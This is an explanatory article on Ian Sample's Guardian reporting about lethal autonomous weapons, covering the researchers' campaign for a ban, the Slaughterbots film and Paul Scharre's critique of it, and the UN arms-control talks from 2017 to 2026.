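# Ian Sample's Guardian reporting on lethal autonomous weapons and the campaign to ban them

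## Ian Sample's reports and the events behind them

Ian Sample is the science editor of the British newspaper the Guardian. In 2017 and 2018 he reported on artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who wanted governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without further human action. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Sample wrote at least three reports on the subject, each with some form of that phrase in its headline. He wrote the first when researchers sent letters to the prime ministers of Australia and Canada, the second a week later when they released a short film, and the third in July 2018 when more than two thousand people signed a pledge never to work on such weapons.

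Sample came to the subject from science journalism. According to *Ian Sample*, his author page on the Canadian news site National Observer, he has a PhD in biomedical materials from Queen Mary, University of London. He worked as a journal editor at the Institute of Physics and as a journalist at New Scientist before joining the Guardian in 2003, and he also presents the Guardian's Science Weekly podcast. His articles on the Canadian site range from moths, crows and bats to microplastics and nuclear fusion.

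This account is based on the headlines, dates and bylines of Sample's articles and on other people's descriptions of them, not on the articles' text. That is enough to establish when he reported and on what occasion, but not to judge his choice of sources, how much space he gave to opponents of a ban, or how hard he pressed the campaigners on their claims.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Neil Davison, a specialist in the field, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention" in the *Conflict Podcast*, a series from the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's RCRC Magazine. Someone still has to activate the weapon, which then strikes when its software matches sensor readings to a stored description of a target. The person who activated it may not know which vehicle or person it will strike, or exactly when.

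A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a pilot on the ground watches the video and decides whether to fire. *Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists* (2017), a summary that James Madison University in the United States posted under the headline of Sample's second report, contrasts these drones, which militaries had long flown, with autonomous weapons. According to the summary, weapons with explosives and target recognition that could find and strike a target without deferring to a human controller were "now within reach". Specialists often describe this difference in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if they must start each attack, on the loop if they supervise and can call the attack off, and out of the loop if the weapon needs no one to do either.

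Beyond this core, the definitions differ in ways that determine what a ban would cover. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit behind both the film and the pledge, used a narrow definition. In its announcement of the pledge, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Ariel Conn (2018) counted only weapons that can identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision, and left out systems that only defend against other weapons. Davison's definition covers the guns that warships have carried since the 1970s to track and shoot down incoming missiles without human approval, while Conn's excludes them.

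A weapon also doesn't need AI to count as autonomous. AI adds speed, specificity and the ability to evade defences, as Scientific American notes, but a much simpler trigger is enough, and on the broadest definitions even a land mine qualifies. France, at the other extreme, reserves the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation, which few if any existing weapons can do. States worked on the question for years before agreeing on a common description in September 2026. Like Davison's, it describes a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without intervention by its operator.

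### The forum in Geneva

The states were talking under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. It had 128 member states in 2025. The treaty works through protocols, each dealing with a particular kind of weapon, so members can add a new prohibition without writing a new treaty. Ban supporters' favorite precedent is the 1995 protocol that outlawed blinding lasers before armies had brought them into wide use.

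In early 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and by the end of the year the CCW's member states had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield credits AI researchers with a key part in getting the subject onto the agenda. Three informal meetings of experts followed, and formal talks began in 2017, as Human Rights Watch recounts.

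The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the member states created in December 2016, holds the formal talks. Any member state may send a delegation, and 86 countries took part in the first session, from 13 to 17 November 2017. *Report on Activities*, an account of that month's meetings by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, describes how the group operates. Invited experts speak on panels and take questions from delegates. Campaigners can attend and make statements, but only states may submit working papers. The GGE cannot ban anything by itself. At the end of its sessions it adopts a report, which goes to the annual meeting of the treaty's members, where they decide what the group does next.

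It also has to adopt its report by consensus, so any delegation can block a text. By Wareham's count, 22 states supported a ban by the end of the November 2017 meetings, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred states, wanted to start negotiating new law. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed even a politically binding commitment. Any one of those four could have blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Drafters who need everyone's assent also tend to write only what the most reluctant government will accept.

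So much happened in one fortnight of November 2017 because unpaid dues had delayed the first GGE session. The treaty's officers had planned it for April, moved it to August and then cancelled it because states had not paid. Brazil, which owed most of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010, paid what it owed later in the year, and the meeting could go ahead. Researchers who wanted to influence the opening session therefore had one week to target, and two of Sample's three reports appeared just before it or as it opened.

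### Three reports, three occasions

The earliest of these reports, "Ban killer robots, experts urge Australian and Canadian leaders", appeared on 6 November 2017. AI researchers in the two countries had written to their prime ministers, Malcolm Turnbull and Justin Trudeau, asking them to back a ban. Sample's article is first in the list of English-language coverage that an intern at Human Rights Watch compiled for Wareham's report. A dozen or so other pieces on the letters followed within days, many of them in Australian and Canadian outlets. Some were by academics who backed the cause, including one in Business Insider by Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales who went to Geneva with the campaign's delegation the following week.

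"Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists" came next. Wareham dates it 12 November, though the article's link is dated 13 November, the day the GGE opened. The article was prompted by *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. FLI released the film on 12 November with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and its backers showed it in Geneva during the week of the talks. At least one later write-up of the film cites Sample's article for both the plot and Russell's closing appeal to viewers, so the article evidently covered both.

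More than thirty of the English headlines in Wareham's list refer to the film or video, and nearly all of them are dated after Sample's. The full list has at least 369 articles. Of these, 161 are in English, including two by Sample, and Spanish and German are the next most common languages. The campaign was counting its own publicity and had reason to count generously, but even a much stricter count would leave the Guardian as one of many outlets. This counts against crediting or blaming a single reporter for the public image of these weapons in 2017.

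*Thousands of scientists pledge not to help build killer AI robots* (Sample, 2018) covers a pledge that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had announced on 18 July 2018 at a large annual AI conference in Stockholm. Conn reports that 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed by that day. FLI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the page where people sign, has since passed 5,200 signatures.

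"Thousands of scientists" is a slightly generous description of the first 2,400 signatories, because not all of them were scientists. Those Conn names include Elon Musk and a British member of parliament, and the line beneath the Guardian's headline mentions the chief executive of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Editors usually write headlines, so this is weak evidence of how Sample handled the story.

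Common Dreams' *World's Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Pledge* (2018) quotes a Guardian interview with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal who signed the pledge. Bengio argued that public shaming could work even on countries that stay outside a treaty. The United States never signed the treaty banning land mines, he said, and yet "American companies have stopped building land mines." Common Dreams does not name the interviewer, who was probably Sample, judging by the date and subject.

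The Guardian was again not the only outlet to report the story. Fortune published Meyer's (2018) *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* the same morning.

In all three cases, supporters of a ban created the occasion with the diplomatic calendar in mind. The letters went out a week before the GGE's first session, and the film came out on its eve. The pledge came about six weeks before the August 2018 session, and Conn wrote that its signatories hoped to push lawmakers towards an international agreement. Belfield calls the mass open letter a key tactic of the movement. A pledge with famous names on it works in much the same way, by giving reporters a number, a date and someone to quote. This is common, since science desks rely largely on announcements, but it means the campaign had more influence than the Guardian over when Sample's reports appeared. Whether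 their content also favoured the campaign is a separate question.

### The podcast, and the work of colleagues

Two years later, Sample met Russell again, this time in the studio, for *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking about superintelligent AI*, an episode of the Guardian's Science Weekly from 18 October 2019. Its published summary covers Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns of a future in which machines outsmart people, and what might be done to make sure the machines benefit humanity. The summary does not mention weapons. Russell was by then one of the best-known advocates of a ban, so the subject may well have come up, but no available evidence shows that it did, and the episode does not belong on a list of Sample's reporting on autonomous weapons.

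Two well-known Guardian stories from the same period are easy to misattribute to Sample. In August 2017 his colleague Samuel Gibbs reported an open letter to the United Nations from the heads of robotics and AI companies. James Madison University's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017) preserves the headline and a one-sentence summary. In April 2018 another colleague, Benjamin Haas, covered a threatened boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a South Korean university. According to Belfield, KAIST had opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, a leading arms company. Fearing that the centre would work on autonomous weapons, 50 researchers said they would stop all collaboration with any part of the university. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons.

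The Guardian also published pieces by writers outside its staff in November 2017. On 15 November, midway through the GGE's first session, it ran an opinion article by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati headlined "I'm a pacifist, so why don't I support the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots?" The newspaper's readers could therefore find a dissenting researcher that week, though not necessarily in Sample's reports. On 17 November it carried an AFP report on the close of the talks.

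In later years other Guardian writers took up military AI. *Autonomous AI warfare*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Alan Dix, cites four of the newspaper's articles on AI in war: one from 2023 on Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, one from March 2026 on the bombing of a school in Iran, and two from June 2026 on whether autonomous drones could follow a moral code. None has Sample's byline. He was still science editor and a host of Science Weekly in May 2026, but his co-host Madeleine Finlay presented the podcast's March 2026 episode on AI in warfare, *Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war?*

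## The scientists' case for a ban, and the dispute over Slaughterbots

Many of the same people signed the appeals that AI researchers issued between 2015 and 2018, but the appeals do not all make the same demand for a ban. One of the letters never uses the word "ban", and the last document is mainly a promise about what the signatories themselves would do.

### The letters

Researchers announced the first letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover only offensive weapons, so it could still allow guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. It would also cover only weapons beyond "meaningful human control", a term the letter does not define but which usually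 means that a person must have real control over each attack. The letter gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description. It excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human operators choose every target.

The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owned them, but said it would also make going to war easier. Their main worry was that a global arms race would start and the weapons would proliferate. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need expensive materials that are hard to get, so every major military could mass-produce them and some would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their whole field.

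Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak endorsed the letter. In an early tally, the Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 (about 15 per cent) from AI and robotics researchers. By August 2017, more than 3,100 researchers had signed (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Total signatures have since reached 34,378. Three thousand researchers is a lot for one field, but most of the signatures came from the general public.

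Toby Walsh, who had helped to organise the first letter, released another in Melbourne in August 2017, this time from industry. According to UNSW's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed the letter, which urged the UN to ban the weapons. The signatories included Elon Musk and DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The release described the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies.

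The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), is milder. The founders offered technical advice to the GGE, regretted the cancellation of its August meeting, and asked governments to work hard at preventing an arms race, protecting civilians and avoiding instability. They closed by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but did not use the word "ban" anywhere in the letter. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the release.

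Because of this difference, the 116 signatures do not necessarily represent 116 calls for a ban. Some signatories certainly wanted one, including Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, who called for a ban in the press release. But a founder who preferred strict rules to a prohibition could also have signed the letter in good conscience. The Guardian's headline that month, about 116 experts calling for an "outright ban", matches the press release better than the letter.

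The two letters of 2 November 2017 leave no such doubt. They share most of their wording. The Canadian letter, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), asks Justin Trudeau to announce support for a ban at the Geneva talks and to work with other states on a new international agreement. Canada would be the twentieth country to support a ban. The Australian letter, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), makes the same request of Malcolm Turnbull and the same claim that weapons without meaningful human control "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line".

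Each group also appealed to its country's history. The Canadians reminded Trudeau of the Ottawa Treaty against land mines, which a Canadian foreign minister had initiated, and added that Trudeau's father had first appointed that minister to the cabinet. The Australians cited their country's record on nuclear non-proliferation and its new seat on the UN Human Rights Council.

Walsh counted 122 Australian signatories in The Conversation's *Dear Prime Minister*, which fits the campaign's figure of more than 120. The Canadian numbers vary more. Wareham gives more than 135, Futurism's *Australian and Canadian AI Experts Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban* gives 216, and the University of Ottawa's page now has more than 650, probably because people kept signing after the launch. Neither government did as the researchers asked. On the first day of the talks, Brazil and Iraq became the twentieth and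 twenty-first countries to support a ban, but Australia and Canada were not on the campaign's list of supporters the following February.

Walsh had two different concerns behind his support for a ban. He wrote that he worried most about "stupid AI", meaning machines that would make life-and-death decisions they were not yet able to make correctly. In the longer term, as the weapons improved, he expected them to upset the balance between states and become weapons of mass destruction. Better targeting would therefore add to his second concern even as it reduced the first.

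### The pledge

People who signed the 2018 pledge asked governments for laws against lethal autonomous weapons, as an open letter might, but they also made a commitment of their own. In the text on the Future of Life Institute site, they promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. This commitment takes effect on signature and does not depend on consensus in Geneva. For a company such as Google DeepMind, which signed as an organisation, it means turning down business involving these weapons. In *About the LAWS Pledge*, Conn (2018) quotes Max Tegmark describing the change as a shift "from talk to action".

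It is unclear how much the pledge binds anyone, because it has no penalty, no procedure for checking compliance and no definition of "support". If a researcher publishes a better method for recognising objects in video and an arms company builds it into a weapon, the researcher decides whether that breaks the promise. Most signatories probably gave up little if the 2015 letter was right that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons. The pledge is more likely to work through stigma, by making it awkward for a laboratory to take a weapons contract and harder for it to recruit if it does. The threatened boycott of KAIST a few months earlier had relied on the same kind of pressure.

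The pledge also adds to the reasons in the 2015 letter. Its signatories object that a machine might take a life and nobody could be held to account, and that autonomous weapons remove the "risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing. They warn that such weapons could be a tool of oppression, especially when combined with surveillance data. Tegmark compared AI weapons to bioweapons and wanted governments to treat them the same way, but the pledge stresses that they differ because one group acting alone could too easily start an arms race that no existing institution could manage.

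### The film

*Slaughterbots* dramatises these warnings. As Crowder (2017) recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, demonstrating a palm-sized drone on stage. The drone has a camera, face recognition and a small shaped charge, an explosive that concentrates its force in one direction. It flies at a dummy's head and detonates. The executive then plays footage of drones killing a group of men and assures the audience that "these are all bad guys", a line that Labocine, a site for science films, quotes in its summary. The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* quotes the sales pitch's promise to remove an enemy "virtually risk-free".

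Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and use them to kill members of the US Congress and, later, student activists. Larger drones blow holes in walls to let the small ones through. Nobody in the film finds out who is responsible.

Stewart Sugg directed the film from a script by Matt Wood, and the British company Space Digital produced it. The crew shot some of it in Edinburgh, where the streets were empty on a Sunday morning, and added all the drones afterwards by computer. Stuart Russell appears as himself for about forty seconds at the end. He tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation", because it shows the results of combining and shrinking existing technologies. He says AI could greatly benefit humanity, even in defence, but letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom".

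On 13 November 2017, the first day of the GGE's talks, Russell screened the film at a side event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held for delegates. Walsh introduced the session and presented the Australian and Canadian letters. Russell later said he had wanted to give people something more realistic to picture than the Terminator.

### From cheap parts to mass destruction

Russell first points out that small quadcopters, cameras, face-recognition software and explosives all existed in 2017, and that a weapon like the one in the film would need little else. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested the least familiar part, a tiny shaped charge, by firing it at a model head, and concluded that a person would have very little chance of surviving. The Economist examined the film's feasibility in December 2017 and found that an important piece was still missing, because drones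 could not yet coordinate with one another as they do on screen. It thought the whole package might become feasible in the foreseeable future.

The next step is cost. As the signatories of the 2015 letter had pointed out, nothing in such a weapon is rare.

Autonomy matters most in the third step. Somebody has to fire each rifle, and a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so killing ten thousand people has always required either many willing killers or a very powerful bomb. A weapon that finds its own victims removes that requirement, because one person can launch a thousand of them as easily as one. The number of deaths then depends on how many weapons the attacker can afford. Russell said this is why autonomous weapons are bound to become capable of mass killing: "you can launch as many as you want". He had already warned of "vast swarms of lethal microdrones" in the August 2017 press release,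 and a campaigner had made a similar case two years earlier in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

Unlike a nuclear bomb, such a weapon could also target specific people, such as the members of one ethnic group or everyone on a list. That would make it attractive to the terrorists and repressive governments who get hold of it in the last step.

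In the film, the executive claims that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city. He does not name the city, and how plausible the claim is depends heavily on the city's size. Half of a city of a million people is 500,000, which works out to $50 per death. Each drone destroys itself when it attacks, so the buyer would need at least 500,000 of them, and the $50 would have to cover the drone, its camera and processor, the explosive, and a share of every drone that missed. For a city of 100,000, the budget rises to $500 per death and the minimum order falls to 50,000 drones. The claim is much more plausible for the smaller city, where the attack would still kill 50,000 people, a death toll on the scale of a nuclear attack.

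### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. On 22 December 2017, when the film had more than two million views, he attacked it in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban.

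Scharre accepted that people could build the drones. His quarrel was with four further assumptions, which Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, reproduces in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), where he argues that the answer to such weapons is better military technology:

1. Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence against them exists.
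3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He said the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that something "as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. He recommended several layers of defence against the larger drones that blast through walls. He also doubted that a ban would help, because the technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon was already too widespread for any treaty to keep it from terrorists. He wasn't sure a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they are fairly good at hitting only their intended targets.

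Scharre describes terrorists as unable to get the weapons in one passage and impossible to stop in another, but the two claims are consistent because they concern different scales. He expected terrorists to build a few crude weapons, which no treaty would prevent, but not to obtain tens of thousands of reliable ones, which only a state could manufacture.

The film's terrorist massacre requires all four assumptions to hold, but the case for a ban never rested on terrorists alone. A government would need neither a leak nor a terrorist organisation to turn such drones on its own population, so the third and fourth assumptions don't apply. Scharre came close to conceding this in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). He pointed out that dictators have sometimes fallen because their security forces refused to fire on fellow citizens, as happened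 in parts of the Eastern Bloc at the end of the Cold War. He called the worry that autonomous weapons could remove that check "very valid".

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Tegmark replied to Scharre in the same magazine on 23 January 2018, in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. They focused on mass destruction, and wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could be scaled up enough to cause it. They also thought history contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would be useless or harmful, and called the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "wishful thinking".

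By his next article, the disagreement had narrowed. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to two recent attacks by non-state groups, who had used 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted that such attacks would become more common, larger and more autonomous, and would eventually involve swarms. He still thought these groups were unlikely to attack on a scale that deserved the name "mass destruction". In the opening, which CNAS also published, he observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because the outcome depends as much on politics and institutions as on engineering.

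This seems right, and it limits how much the AI researchers' signatures can show. The researchers are experts on whether the drones would work, but they have no special authority on whether governments would order half a million of them or guard them properly. Scharre knew more about how armies behave, though his argument relied on the good sense of institutions he had spent years in.

### Drones since 2017

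The war in Ukraine has tested parts of both cases. *Moving Targets*, a July 2025 article in the counterterrorism journal of the US military academy at West Point, describes how off-the-shelf quadcopters, racing drones and one-way attack drones became potent weapons there. They are cheap, easy to adapt and able to get past traditional defences. That supports the early steps of Russell's argument, but it is much weaker evidence for the decisive one, because many of these drones still have a human pilot. Ordinary battlefield use also doesn't support Scharre's first assumption, about governments using micro-drones for mass killing.

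The film's claim that nobody can protect themselves looks less convincing now, as does the confidence that chicken wire would protect them. The West Point list of countermeasures still includes physical barriers, along with jamming and interception. Jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, but engineers have found ways round it. Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports a Ukrainian prototype that would cut those fibres with spinning razor wire, though it may not work. Other drones do without a link to the pilot. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares*, autonomous features helped Russia's Orlan-10 drones to evade Ukrainian countermeasures. One analyst in that article expects neither side to gain a lasting advantage.

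This gives armies a reason to want autonomy that has nothing to do with mass killing, because a drone that needs no signal is harder to stop. Scharre was therefore wrong to be so dismissive of the second assumption. Defences exist, but one of the main ones encourages armies to adopt the technology that the campaigners want to ban. Nets also protect a vehicle or a building far better than they protect a crowd in the street.

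Terrorists have so far behaved more as Scharre expected. The Cipher Brief reported that some experts were baffled that terrorists had not yet carried out the kind of armed drone attack the experts feared. Commenters on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a LessWrong post, suggested that a shortage of capable and determined attackers may matter more than a shortage of weapons, since trucks and rifles have been available for decades and terrorists have rarely made full use of them. This is a forum argument, not a finding, and the West Point article treats wider adoption of drones by extremists as a serious prospect.

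Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The admission that the drones were not widespread is more credible than the claim that they had been used, since campaigners have every reason to describe the weapons as common. At the UN talks, Tegmark spoke of weapons that already "enable atrocities".

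The 2015 signatories were therefore right that such weapons were years away, not decades. So far they have been wrong about how quickly the weapons would become cheap and ubiquitous, and no treaty was in force to explain the delay. Ukraine is a poor guide to the danger Scharre took seriously, that a ruler could use autonomous weapons if his troops refused to shoot, because both armies there have soldiers willing to fight.

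## The case against a ban, and the UN talks from 2017 to 2026

The governments that oppose a ban argue that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, that autonomy could spare civilians, that rivals would ignore a prohibition, and that it is too early to write one. None of these arguments depends on Scharre being right about terrorists and micro-drones. Three of the governments that resisted a ban in 2017 were still resisting binding rules in November 2026.

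### Existing law

International humanitarian law applies to every weapon, old or new. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Opponents of a ban argue that it would add nothing useful, because using a weapon that can't meet these rules is already illegal and there is no reason to prohibit one that can.

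British proposals at the UN talks in 2022 fit this view. The UK offered a document on how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and joined the US, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing a set of "principles and good practices", according to a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. AI researchers in Australia and Canada had asked for a ban five years earlier.

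In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch replied to sixteen of the critics' contentions. On distinction, it argued that machines would struggle to tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, because this requires judging intentions from cues such as tone of voice and body language. Ten years of progress in AI have weakened this forecast.

Its argument about proportionality has held up better. The usual legal test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, and Human Rights Watch holds that someone must apply this test to conditions at the moment of the strike. Suppose a commander sends a weapon towards an ammunition depot while the road beside it is empty, but a school bus is passing when the weapon arrives. The commander's judgment was sound when he made it but is now out of date, so the weapon would have to make a new one.

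Some critics would therefore allow autonomous weapons only where there are few civilians, such as in deserts or under the sea. Human Rights Watch answered that defenders of cluster munitions had also talked about using them in empty deserts, before armies used them in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The guns that protect ships from missiles are a partial counterexample, because for decades navies have used them mostly for that purpose.

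It is also unclear who would answer for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. A war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no state of mind. Its commander did not order that particular killing and may not have foreseen it. The doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they should have prevented, doesn't fit either, since the machine has committed no crime in the legal sense. Victims who sued would face the immunity that protects governments and, in the US, many of their contractors.

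Two critics quoted by Human Rights Watch thought it wrong to give up a real reduction in battlefield harm just so that there is always a person to blame. Others denied that there was an accountability gap, arguing that a human can be responsible for a weapon without controlling each engagement. A government could close much of the gap by making commanders liable for whatever they launch, but that would probably require new law, which opponents of a ban say is unnecessary.

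### Civilian deaths

The US has argued that states should not stigmatise autonomy. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Tom Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, called this a regular theme of American statements to the GGE. The American delegation said autonomy might reduce the risk to civilians and help a commander's intentions take effect, and pointed out that armed forces had used autonomous functions for decades.

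That history gives some cause for concern. Watts and his colleague Ingvild Bode studied air defence systems, where the operator's job has changed from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Operators sometimes seem to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was selecting targets, because the system worked too fast and the task was too complex. Someone with the authority to call off an attack may therefore be unable to do so in time.

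At the GGE's first session in 2017, an expert on the military effects panel said autonomous weapons would cause less "collateral damage". Delegates from Egypt and Sierra Leone, and a representative of the University of Birmingham, questioned this. Wareham reports the dispute but not the expert's evidence or the critics' reasons.

Even if autonomous weapons did less harm in each attack, that would not settle whether to ban them, because they could also lead to more attacks. The signatories of the 2015 open letter feared that the weapons would make it easier to go to war. If the weapons halved civilian deaths per attack but governments launched three times as many attacks, total deaths would rise by half. No one yet has the figures to tell which effect would be larger.

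### Rivals and inspectors

Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the 2015 letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports this and announces a reply that Tegmark wrote with Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. Tegmark disagreed with Wallace but thanked him for putting the arguments in the open. A ban is unrealistic if states won't agree to it or obey it, and dangerous if it leaves the states that obey weaker than the ones that cheat.

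Watts found a similar worry behind British policy, which appears to be based on the assumption that the UK will have to respond in kind if adversaries build increasingly autonomous weapons. He warned that this reasoning can become self-reinforcing, because each country's programme gives another country a reason to start its own. Opponents of a ban assume that any treaty would have to hold up despite this arms race, while supporters want a treaty in order to stop it. Much therefore depends on whether anyone could detect violations.

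Two experts told the GGE in November 2017 that states could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry. Under that treaty, governments declare relevant stocks and factories, and international inspectors visit to check them, including at commercial plants that make chemicals for peaceful purposes. The comparison is attractive because AI also has peaceful uses. The panelists seemed to agree that a ban would not interfere with those uses, and one, Sean Legassick, confirmed that DeepMind as an institution supported a ban.

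The comparison is weak on verification, because inspectors can sample a nerve agent, whereas autonomy may be a matter of software. The Switchblade 300, an American munition small enough for a backpack, shows the difficulty. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, says that an operator must approve each strike and can call it off, but company officials have also said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". A fully autonomous version could look identical on the outside to one that needs an operator's approval.

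Watts and Bode had this problem when they catalogued such weapons from public sources. They generally couldn't determine whether a weapon counted as autonomous, because they couldn't verify what its operator did before a strike. Inspectors with access to the code and test records would learn more than Watts and Bode could, though an army could install different software after the inspectors left. The experts' claim is plausible for large programmes, whose contracts, tests and training leave evidence, but much less plausible for a few modified drones.

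### "Too early", and the British definition

In November 2017 the US and UK told the GGE that it was "too early" to support a prohibition. Israel cited the weapons' "futuristic nature" and the differences of opinion about them, and recommended a careful, incremental approach. France and Germany also thought a prohibition was premature. The lack of an agreed definition gave this argument some force, since a ban has to say what it covers, but it also gave governments an incentive to choose their definitions carefully.

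The UK's definition was unusually demanding. In August 2017, three months before the talks opened, the Ministry of Defence published a doctrine on unmanned aircraft that described fully autonomous weapons as machines able to "understand higher-level intent" and to decide on a course of action without relying on human oversight. Under this definition, a drone that recognised a tank and dived at it was only automated, however little a human was involved, because it did not understand why its commander wanted the tank destroyed.

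No existing weapon could pass that test, and perhaps none ever will. The government could therefore deny that it had or wanted autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The same doctrine classed the Phalanx, a gun on British warships, as "automated", although in automatic mode it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. In November 2022, British air power doctrine still said the country had "no intention of developing" armed autonomous aircraft. Watts asked for clarification because the armed forces had ordered the Switchblade 300.

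Critics, including a House of Lords committee in 2018, objected that the definition set the threshold for autonomy too high and differed from those other states used, which made it hard for the UK to lead the international debate. Watts agreed with both complaints. The ministry had withdrawn the doctrine by the time he gave evidence in 2023, when he urged it to move closer to the American definition. The Pentagon's definition, like Davison's, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, so it includes a Phalanx in automatic mode.

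Since 2022 the UK has opposed weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". This wording is more useful than the old definition because it applies to weapons that somebody could build. It is looser than a demand for human control over each attack, since a government could argue that the people who design, test and deploy a weapon are involved in its lifecycle. The UK's present view of a treaty is less clear. It was not among a large group of states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in 2025, but news agencies did not name it as one of the main opponents of binding rules in November 2026.

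Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland had seen the danger of this sort of definition in 2017, when they objected to limiting the talks to future technologies. The wider argument about definitions became much weaker in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia, the US and Israel still opposed binding rules two months later, so the lack of a definition can't have been their only reason.

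### The first formal session

The usual figures for the GGE's first session in November 2017, 86 countries present and 22 for a ban, come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham records that Uganda was the last to join the 22, on the Thursday, and that Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and the Non-Aligned Movement also favoured a moratorium until states could agree on a ban. China, Japan, Latvia, South Korea, Russia and the US opposed any action at that stage.

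As a compromise, France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither legally binding. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the proposal.

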